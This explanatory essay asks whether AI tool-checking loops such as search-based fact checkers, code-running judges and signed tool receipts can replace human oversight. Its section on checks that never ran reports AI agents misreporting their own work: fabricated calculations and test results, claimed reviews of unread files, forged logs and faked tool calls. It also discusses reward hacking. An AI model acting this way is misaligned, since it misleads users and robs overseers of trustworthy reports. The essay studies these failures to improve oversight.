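# Whether AI self-checking against external tools can replace human oversight

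## What a tool-checking loop is, and what human overseers do

Large language models, the AI systems that write text and code by predicting what comes next, make mistakes that read as fluently as their correct output. Developers increasingly address this with tool-checking loops, in which a system tests its output against something outside the model, such as a web search, a test suite or a proof checker, and then accepts, revises, rejects or scores the output based on the result. These loops do work that people used to do. Whether they could replace human oversight as a whole depends on how well each kind of check performs and on what human overseers do, which includes much more than catching mistakes.

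### One loop from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for a short paragraph on the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and the model's training data ends in early 2026. The draft makes three factual claims: Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the problem in 1939, Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and nobody has settled it in any dimension above one. Before the user sees anything, the system picks out these claims, turns each into a search query and reads the results. MathWorld's encyclopedia entry *Jacobian Conjecture* supports the claim about Keller, and Monash Lens' explanatory article *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* supports the one about Smale. Both pages contradict the third claim, reporting a counterexample from July 2026 that refutes the conjecture in every dimension from three upwards and leaves the two-dimensional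 case open. The system rewrites that sentence, may search again to check the new wording, and delivers the paragraph.

The model that writes the draft is the generator. In the next step, claim selection, the system decides which statements to test. The search engine is the external tool, a source of evidence outside the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Either the generator or a second model reads the evidence and gives a verdict, typically "supported", "contradicted" or "undecided", and the system then acts on the verdict. The tool and the model that reads the evidence together make up the checker.

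Each of these parts can go wrong separately. If the paragraph also misexplains the conjecture and the system never picks out that sentence, three good verdicts on other claims won't catch the error. Coverage is the share of the important claims or qualities in an output that the check tests. Wording can also make a claim wrong. Keller "posed" the problem in 1939, but it would be wrong to say he "first stated" it, since MathWorld traces the two-dimensional version to a flawed proof that Ludwig Kraus published in 1884.

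The tool can also return bad evidence. In November 2004 Mel Hochster, an expert in the field, announced by email that Carolyn Dean had proved the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture. Agol (2004), in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, forwarded the email to a public newsgroup, and the archived message carries no correction. Peter Woit later noted, in an update to his blog post *Proof of the Jacobian Conjecture* (2004), that Dean had found a gap in the proof. A checker that reads only the email will reject the correct statement that the two-dimensional case is open, which is a false alarm. If the system then rewrites the sentence to credit Dean with a proof and tests it against the same email, the checker will accept a wrong output, which is a false pass. The errors left among accepted outputs are the residual error.

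In this example, the system uses the verdict to correct the output. It can also use the verdict to choose among outputs, as when the generator writes twenty drafts and the system keeps the one that does best in the check. Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system, as a clever form of guess-and-check, suited to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. The developer can also use the verdict as a reward in training, by converting it to a number and adjusting the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Unlike the other two uses, this changes the generator itself, which may learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task, a failure known as reward hacking.

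Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is easier to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. Wei also observes that benchmarks which are hard to verify struggle to become popular, so this evidence is biased in the law's favour. Still, anyone with an easy and reliable check has most of what they need to build a training signal.

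### Why checking can be easier than producing

The Jacobian conjecture is a very clean example. A polynomial map in three dimensions sends a point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant, computed from the map's partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near each point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, one can undo the map within a small neighbourhood. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere. One map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place refutes this, because no map can then send both points back.

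Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted such a map on 20 July 2026 after putting the problem to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and several independent mathematicians have since confirmed it, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The three coordinates of F(x, y, z) are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
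- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the two facts that establish the counterexample. The determinant equals −2 everywhere, and the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). School arithmetic is enough to check the second fact. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates come to zero in the same way. Checking the determinant takes some patient algebra by hand, but computer algebra software does it in a moment. Tao calls the full check "an extremely quick verification".

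The map was hard to find, and Tao judged brute force highly unlikely to succeed. The map's coordinates have degree up to seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18, and all 1,329 coefficients other than the constant term have to vanish. The three coordinates together have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each general polynomial of degree seven in three variables.

The problem was hard, but the answer was easy to check because it was a counterexample, which a reader can test by substituting numbers and comparing the results. A long argument is harder to check because every step must be right. Hochster spent about a hundred hours going through every detail of Dean's argument in 2004, wrote "It is correct", and was mistaken. By then, at least five published proofs had already turned out to be wrong. Software can make checking even a counterexample easier. In *Formal Verification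 of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked Alpöge's map with Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed logical rules. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement.

Most work is less convenient to check. Wei lists sudoku among the tasks that are hard to solve but trivial to check, and adding two 900-digit numbers among those that take about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks take more work to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but a trial of its benefits would take years. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it, so the opening example belongs in this last group, at least for a person working by hand.

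Once someone has done the hard thinking needed to prepare an answer key or a good set of test cases, they can check any number of solutions quickly. A layperson can see that a site like Instagram loads photographs, but not whether it leaks passwords, so Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether such a site works needs qualification. A claim is checkable if an available tool can determine whether it is true using an acceptable amount of time and money, and usually only some of the claims about a product are checkable.

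### Why human evaluation runs short

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. This supervision takes the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to stay effective once models reach broadly human-level performance. An older definition, from Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerns making good use of limited human oversight in training. That problem can arise even when supervisors understand all the work, because their attention is limited.

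Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that roughly this is happening in software. They examined code changes in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Meanwhile, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% on changes with it. The share of changes without detected AI use that got a formal review from another person held steady at about 80%. Comments are an imperfect proxy for attention, since cleaner code would also attract fewer of them, and Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as suggestive of reduced attention, not as proof.

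The pressure is greater inside the companies that build the models. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to a company post that Fortune (2026) covered in June. Another June article in Fortune (2026), on the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny, reports that once writing code stopped being the bottleneck, reviewing it became one, and the company gave the reviewing to a team of Claude instances.

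Expertise is a second constraint. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) considers people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the programming to a model. These users can neither fully specify the result nor verify it, and reviewing a large codebase for them takes substantial skill. Time is another constraint, because an agent, meaning a model that carries out a series of actions on its own, may act faster than anyone can review its work (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) frames the problem around systems that may exceed people in speed, scale or knowledge of a field. Any one of these constraints can make oversight difficult without the others. Hochster, for example, had the expertise and only one proof to read, but still needed a hundred hours.

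Researchers have proposed several ways around the shortage. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. Other schemes break a hard task into pieces that people can check, then combine the judgements, although *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether such schemes work for research tasks without crisp answers. A tool check adds evidence that does not come from a model, which these methods do not supply by themselves. The verdict still usually depends on a model, which chooses the query and reads the result.

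### The jobs of a human overseer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. One of their examples is an AI tool that flags possible bleeding in head scans. Tracing how a hospital uses this tool helps distinguish jobs that are often grouped together as "oversight".

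One job of a human overseer is to find errors. For example, a radiologist compares the regions an AI flagged with the scan and notices a missed bleed or a false one. Most people picture this job when they think of oversight, and it is the one closest to what a tool-checking loop does.

Someone also has to supply the training signal, by labelling scans or rating outputs so that the model learns what to produce. Gaube and colleagues, who write about systems in use, mostly leave this out. For machine-learning researchers, it is often the main concern. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents scalable oversight as the problem of providing accurate training supervision when tasks are too complex for people to verify directly. The two literatures use "oversight" for work done at different times and often in different places.

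Deciding what counts as good is another separate job. For example, the scan can't show how many false alarms a hospital should tolerate to avoid one missed bleed. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness in this job, but it also exists where nothing ethical is at stake. Mathematicians still differ over how valuable the Jacobian counterexample is, even though it is correct. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, said the result can be checked but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story", and that Andrew Blumberg wanted an answer people could learn something from.

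An overseer also needs the power to stop or correct the system, which may mean overriding one report, halting the tool, or sending it back for retraining. Gaube and colleagues say this power requires enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to take it. The last job is to answer for the result to a patient, a court or an employer. Bodkin and colleagues assign this job to whoever directed the work and accepted its results, however much of the work AI did. Gaube and colleagues warn that when an organisation gives someone this job without the power to intervene, it creates only an illusion of human control.

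One person rarely does all of this. In the hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy, and a compliance officer can require retraining. A loop might therefore take over one person's work entirely without changing a colleague's.

### Three senses of "replace"

Saying that self-checking replaces human oversight can mean that it replaces the person who inspects each output. That person finds errors and, when the verdict feeds into training, supplies the training signal. Anthropic's use of Claude instances to review code is a move in this direction. The fair comparison is between the errors that remain after the loop runs and those that would have remained after the replaced reviewer checked the same outputs, taking coverage into account.

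It can also mean, more loosely, that the loop helps that person judge more than they could alone. The jobs are again finding errors and providing the training signal, but the person remains involved. Bowman and colleagues describe an experimental set-up that suits this case, called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts step in only at the end to assess how well the non-experts did. Here the person with the loop has to outperform the person without it. If the loop alone does as well as the person with the loop, the person adds nothing to the inspection.

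In the most demanding sense of replacement, the loop takes over from the person who sets the standard for what is acceptable, has the power to stop or correct the system, and is responsible for the outcome. A low error rate is relevant to whether anyone should hand over these jobs, but it cannot settle the question, because someone must decide what counts as an error before measuring the rate.

The senses are easier to separate in theory than in an organisation. A company can stop reading its code line by line but keep a named engineer responsible for it, which looks like replacement in the first sense only. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that this arrangement works, arguing that the engineer's approval means nothing if the engineer no longer understands the code.

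## How a model chooses a tool and reads its result

The simplest way for a model to check its work is to reread it, which takes only one or two more model calls and no search engine or test suite. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, and its uneven results are the main argument for using a tool.

### Rereading without a tool

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model a question, had it review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review attached. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

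Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the stopping rule. The experimenters had compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the answer was right. With that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the everyday-knowledge questions. But the rule also keeps a right answer from being changed to a wrong one, so even random switching would raise the score on a multiple-choice test. Without the key, the models could not tell which of their answers needed changing. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) narrowed the weakness to finding mistakes, since models could repair a mistake once someone had told them where it was.

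Those models are now three years old, and newer ones do better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models and found gains in most settings. The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A solution to one of these problems, like the Jacobian counterexample, is hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on them rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the same model changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

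Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than the rereading. Stav and colleagues compared one call to the model with two or three, but did not test a majority vote using the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues had found that, with nine responses each, majority voting reached 88.2% on the word problems, while copies of a model that criticised each other's answers reached 83.0%.

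Stronger models may also have less to gain. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate because stronger models' errors are deeper. The figures from Stav and colleagues only partly fit this. On open-ended BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview repaired about 9% of its wrong answers and the other four models repaired between 14% and 24%, but on satisfiability it repaired all of its few mistakes. Rereading seems to work when the question contains everything needed to test the answer, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

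### CRITIC, an early tool-based loop

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, set out the alternative as a short procedure:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It writes a query for a tool, such as a search or a program to run, and the software adds the tool's result to the text in front of the model.
3. With that result in view, the model writes a critique of the answer.
4. If the critique finds the answer correct, the loop stops. If not, the model writes a new answer based on the question, the old answer and the critique, and goes back to step 2.

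In their notation, x is the question, yᵢ the current answer and T the tools. The model M samples a critique cᵢ ~ P_M(· | x, yᵢ, T) and then a new answer yᵢ₊₁ ~ P_M(· | x, yᵢ, cᵢ). Without T, this is essentially the procedure that Huang and colleagues tested. Even with tools, both the critique and the new answer are samples from the model.

For factual questions, the tool was Google. The software opened the top result and passed the model at most 400 characters from it. The loop ran for up to three rounds and stopped early if the answer stayed the same through two corrections in a row. This rule only detects that the model has settled on an answer, so the loop can end on a wrong one.

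Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without the tool, so the model had to write its own evidence. On AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT's first answers were right 51.8% of the time. The loop raised this to 62.0% with search and 55.2% without. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the loop raised the score from 32.7% to 40.3% with search and to 33.1% without.

The tool mattered much less when ChatGPT wrote short programs to solve word problems. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% when the model was given its program's output and to 77.0% when it was not, so most of that gain came from having another try. In a third task, making text less offensive, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 19% to 4% when the model received feedback from an automatic toxicity scorer and rose to 22% when it did not. The same scorer also graded the final text, so this result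 partly measures how well the revisions lowered that particular score.

Another comparison shows how much accuracy is lost when the model judges which answers need correcting. When the experimenters used the answer key to restrict corrections to wrong answers, the AmbigNQ score rose from 62.0% to 69.6%. The 7.6-point difference corresponds to initially correct answers that the loop, even with search results, changed to wrong ones.

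### A judge that picks its own tools

Gou and colleagues fixed the tool for each task in advance, but a general-purpose checker has to choose one itself. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built such a checker to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, a common task in AI development. Developers use these judgments to compare and train models, so a checker that judges responses well could replace some of the people who supply the training signal.

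The system begins with a domain assessment, in which a model answers set questions about each of the two responses being compared, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. The answers determine which of three tools run: a fact checker that splits a response into single claims and searches the web for each, a code interpreter that can write and run its own tests, and a version of the interpreter with special instructions for mathematics. A model then reads the tools' findings alongside the prompt and both responses, and picks the better one. If the assessment finds no tool useful, the system falls back on a plain judge, a model that compares the two responses without tools. If a tool looks useful for only one response, the system falls back on the plain judge half the time.

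Findeis and colleagues measured how often each judge agreed with the known correct choice. Guessing would score 50%. With the simple prompt, the model only had to pick the better text. The detailed prompt, from the widely used judge ArenaHard, also had the model write its own answer first for comparison.

| Pairs to judge | Plain judge | Alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
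| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition-level code | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition-level code | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

To make the factual pairs, the researchers took two similar answers and planted one to three errors in one of them. The tools added 18 points to the simple judge's score, but a better prompt alone added 15. Most of the gain therefore did not require web search, though a comparison with the simple judge alone would credit the search with all of it.

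The code results are the strongest evidence for tools. Each pair contained a correct solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4, and every judge without tools did worse than chance, tending to prefer the failed attempt. Findeis and colleagues suggest that these judges may have favoured writing that resembled their own. Judges that could run the code had evidence that did not depend on style.

Results in mathematics were mixed. Besides RewardMATH, the researchers used 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had got wrong. On these, agreement stayed around 56% with tools, and the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every version that used them. The choice of problems may explain the low scores, because GPT-4o also directed the tools, so a model that had misunderstood a problem was writing the program to check it.

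Tools also made judgments worse on easy coding tasks, where there was little room to improve. The GPT-4-class plain judges already agreed with the correct choice more than 97% of the time, and adding tools cut agreement by up to 9 points, perhaps because the code pipeline introduced errors. On short factual questions, the tools helped slightly. On general chat and safety prompts, which the tools were not designed for, agreement fell by less than 2 points, largely because the system fell back on the plain judge in 73.9% of cases.

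Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of these chat and safety cases in which the system had used a tool but chosen the wrong response. In 9 it had picked the wrong tool. For example, when the better response to a dangerous request was a refusal, it sometimes fact-checked both responses and chose the more accurate one. In 18 cases the judge was wrong both with and without tools, and in 6 of those 18 the tool was also unsuitable. These counts come from tasks the tools weren't designed for, so they don't show how often the system fails on code or long factual answers.

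Giving GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without the surrounding steps did not noticeably improve agreement on any of the four datasets the researchers tried. With the detailed prompt, the model often failed to give its verdict in a form the software could read.

All the models in this experiment are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current judges perform. The overall pattern depends less on the particular models. Tools helped most where the judge did poorly without them and the tool could test what made one response better. Where the judge already did well without tools, adding them helped little or made its judgments worse.

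### What the tool leaves to the model

A tool's result depends on the query, which the model writes. A code interpreter runs only the tests it is given, and in the system that Findeis and colleagues built, the model using the interpreter chooses those tests. The final judge receives only that model's conclusion about the run. For web search, a model decides whether a page supports a claim, and the system has no separate check on whether the page is reliable.

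A model can make a sensible query and then not use the result. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which describes AI agents that analyse data about the Earth, reports that an agent running on a cheap model retrieved the same temperature field five times and computed nothing from it. In one run, 35% of the tool calls were duplicates or identical retries of failed calls.

The model also writes the report, where it can mix what the tool returned with information it already had. One of the Earth-science agents wrote that an inland city was about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. The figure was roughly right, but it was not in the supplied data, and a reader could not have told it apart from the numbers that were.

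Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, analyzes an assistant's everyday statement that "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". For this to be true, the assistant must have searched the mailbox, the search must have returned three messages from Alice, and the messages must concern the deadline. The model may have inferred the last part from the text of the emails. Models often get the first part wrong, even though it looks the safest.

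### Checks that never ran

In April 2025 the nonprofit research group Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. Futurism reported that when users questioned results the model had made up, it generated justifications for them, including an account of doing calculations on an external MacBook Pro, which it did not have, and copying the output into the chat.

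Similar cases have appeared since. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes an AI system that gave a user win rates and profit figures, supposedly from tests of a trading strategy, then admitted that it had never run the tests and had invented the figures "to sound authoritative". In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a payment button, reported a confirmation message that never appeared, and then created calendar entries for the supposed booking. Forkast reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model editing a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

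Single cases don't show how common the problem is. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 cases in which an agent misreported its own actions, 10.3% of its sample, but the sample consists of failures, so this percentage is not a rate for ordinary use.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often agents overclaim when reviewing sets of files. They asked agents running on twelve recent models to do tasks such as vetting mathematical proofs before sign-off or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Each set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers then compared each agent's report with the record of what it had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as read if the record contained even one line unique to that file.

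Smyth and colleagues tested agents on review tasks designed to be demanding, with evidence scattered across many files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models were no more candid than weaker ones from the same company. These rates should be lower on simpler work.

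The false reports hid real failures. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. A human reviewer assisted by the loop might notice that something is missing, but if the loop has replaced the reviewer, people see only the false report.

Training has not yet solved the problem. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful, and responded by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

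### Records that the model does not write

Smyth and colleagues could catch these false reports without judging the quality of the reviews, because software had recorded every tool call. The same comparison can run while a system is in use. In Basu's design, the model only requests a tool call, and the surrounding software runs the tool and stores a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, fingerprints of the input and output, and basic facts such as the number of results. The software signs it with a code computed from these details and a secret key. The model never has the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen. Before the user sees the response, the software compares the claims in it with the receipts. If the response says a search found three emails but the receipt records five, the claim fails. A claim also fails if it relies on a receipt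 that doesn't exist.

A transcript is good evidence of an agent's work only if the agent can't edit it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) documents coding agents that forged evidence of their work, including fake terminal logs and, in one case, an invented history of code changes that shifted the blame for a crash. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident that the evaluation group METR investigated, in which agents that expected a grader to inspect their transcripts experimented with tampering. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

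Basu tested receipts on 1,800 made-up scenarios, two-thirds of which contained a planted error. Basu reports that the system caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. The 91% figure looks slightly too high, because the rates Basu lists for six equally common types of error average 87%, ranging from 94.2% for invented tool calls down to 78.4% for invented sources. It is also odd that the system missed about 6% of invented calls, since Basu describes looking up a receipt as a deterministic test. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

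A receipt proves that a tool ran and what it returned, but the tool may have returned something false, or the model may have drawn a bad conclusion from a good result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on papers written by AI research agents, distinguishes invented numbers, which no experiment produced, from misplaced numbers, which an experiment produced but the agent reported for the wrong run or measure. A log that shows only that the experiments took place can expose at most the invented numbers. Catching the misplaced ones requires linking each reported number to the specific run that produced it.

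A model can also make a real tool call that contributes nothing to its answer. OpenAI's tests for deceptive behaviour include one for what it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The Earth-science agents' developers guard against empty calls with a fixed rule that fails any run in which an agent retrieves data three or more times without deriving a statistic from it. They also require every number to have a label showing where it came from, and a tool that can't reach its real source must report a failure instead of substituting invented data. Comparing outputs with records is useful for checking references too. In one literature review, 7 of the 21 article identifiers that an agent cited had never appeared in its search results.

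What a tool returns determines how easily a model's report can be checked against the record. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that concludes a mandatory safety check has failed and then tells the user the opposite. If the check is a program that prints "pass" or "fail", comparing the report with the record immediately shows that the report is false. If the tool returned a page of text that the model had to interpret, the record contains the page but not the model's judgement, so a person or another system has to read the page again to check the report.

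## Checking statements against the web and documents

A model that checks statements against the web relies on its own judgement at every step, from choosing which statements to test to deciding whether a page supports them.

### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Most checkers begin by splitting a text into single claims. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes two operations. Decomposition breaks a sentence into simple statements that each carry one piece of information, and decontextualization rewrites each statement so that it makes sense without the original document. Decomposition alone can leave a claim that nobody can check, such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", an example from Zhao, Liu and colleagues' *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). A checker has to add the film's title before looking it up.

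In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model extracts claims from each sentence in four fixed steps. It checks for verifiable content, restores missing context, identifies how the parts of the sentence relate to each other, and then writes out the claims. It can also stop early and return "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized". Unless the system lists the sentences it drops this way, a user can't tell them from sentences that passed.

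Opinions need a separate rule. The instructions in *TriQua* (2026) treat a reported opinion as the fact that someone expressed it. For example, "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes the claim that critics expressed a positive view. A search can settle whether critics expressed that view, but not whether the film is thrilling.

Splitting a statement into separate claims can also lose meaning. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites evidence that aggressive splitting strips context and adds noise. Suppose a report states that a drug lowered blood pressure because it reduced salt retention. Careless splitting turns this into two claims, that the drug lowered blood pressure and that it reduced salt retention. Both may be true even if the drug lowered blood pressure in some other way, in which case the checker will accept a sentence whose main point is wrong.

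### Search, reading and verdict

The checker next turns each claim into a query, and the results depend on where it searches. FActScore, an early checker, compares every claim in a biography with a single Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because Flaherty's page does not mention this, although the film's page does. Another checker, SAFE, runs five Google searches per claim by default and reads the snippets, the short extracts shown under each link. Zhao and colleagues built a third, BAFE, which searches Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if Wikipedia does not support the claim.

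To compare the three, Zhao and colleagues had people with full internet access label 786 claims from model-written biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority of the labellers on 70.0% of claims, SAFE on 84.5% and BAFE on 89.3%. BAFE also made far fewer searches than SAFE and cost about 7 cents per biography instead of 49. Zhao and colleagues suggest that snippets often lack context, and that SAFE's extra searches mostly brought back duplicates and distractions.

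The checker then has to give a verdict. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, define three, each for a whole sentence:

- **Supported:** at least one source backs every factual claim in the sentence, directly or by valid inference, and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part.
- **Contradictory:** a reliable source refutes at least one claim, and no equally strong evidence supports that claim.
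- **Inconclusive:** no source refutes any part, but at least one claim lacks adequate support.

These definitions require the checker to find sources and compare their credibility. They also distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence, which are easy to confuse in practice. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its checker not to count failure to obtain a source as contradiction. For example, a page behind a paywall leaves a claim unsupported but gives no reason to think the claim is false.

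### Snippets and whole documents

Biographies are easy to check because a date of birth or a film credit usually appears in a single sentence of some source. *DeepFact* tests checkers on harder material, research reports written by AI agents that search and combine many scientific sources. The test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports in fields such as control theory and public health. The researchers planted errors in 120 of these sentences. When scoring, they counted both "contradictory" and "inconclusive" verdicts as "unsupported".

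The table gives results for several checkers, all run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 except in the last row. The two middle columns are calculated from the precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Supported claims it rejected | Accepted claims that were unsupported | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (snippets) | 55.9% | 59% | 24% | negligible |
| FIRE (snippets) | 58.5% | 42% | 31% | negligible |
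| GPT-Researcher (research agent) | 69.1% | 1% | 33% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | 24% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 12% | 14% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | 12% | not reported |

About three-fifths of the sentences in the test set are supported, so a checker that accepted everything would score roughly 60%. The best snippet-based checker, FIRE, did no better than that. Its verdicts were still somewhat informative, because the claims it accepted were supported more often than the average claim in the set.

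The errors snippet-based checkers make are mostly rejections of true claims. The evidence for a technical statement is often spread across a paper, so no single extract contains it, and the checker labels the statement "unsupported". The scoring may have made this worse, because SAFE and FIRE judge single claims, but Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if any claim in it failed. If a checker recognises each true claim 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it would accept a true sentence containing four claims only about half the time.

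GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, makes the opposite mistake. It accepts nearly all true statements but also many false ones, because it treats any source on the right topic as support. One of the real errors in the reports would get past any checker that matches only the topic and the number. A report on language learning stated that positive emotions such as hope correlated with engagement (r = 0.798), while negative emotions such as anxiety reduced participation. The cited study does contain the figure 0.798, but it applies to emotions about achievement as a whole, and the study never separated positive emotions from negative ones.

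DeepFact-Eval, the agent that Huang and colleagues built, first reads the whole report to understand the claim. It then writes several different queries and has a model summarise the documents it finds. Next, it writes follow-up questions for each document to recover details that the claim depends on but the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict. The follow-up questions seem to matter more than the amount of searching, since giving GPT-Researcher a larger search budget raised its cost to $0.28 per claim and lowered its score slightly, to 68.3%.

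Reading this closely is expensive because a report can contain hundreds of claims. At December 2025 prices, checking 300 claims one at a time would cost about $350. Checking related claims in groups of ten would cut the cost to about $63, but in the test, nearly a quarter of the claims accepted this way were unsupported.

The scores may also overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because the final labels may reflect its own way of reading evidence. Specialists settled those labels partly by reviewing verdicts from DeepFact-Eval and earlier agents, since on their own they had judged only 60.8% of the known-answer items correctly. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims labelled by other researchers, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of 188 labels. Huang and colleagues estimate that correcting faulty labels would raise this to 94.7%, but they extrapolate from only ten disagreements that their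 experts could resolve.

Even with GPT-5, about one accepted claim in eight was unsupported. The rate should be lower in ordinary reports, since the test set contains planted errors and the researchers picked claims that looked risky. But a person who relies on the verdicts instead of inspecting the report still couldn't tell which accepted claims are wrong.

### What a source says and what is true

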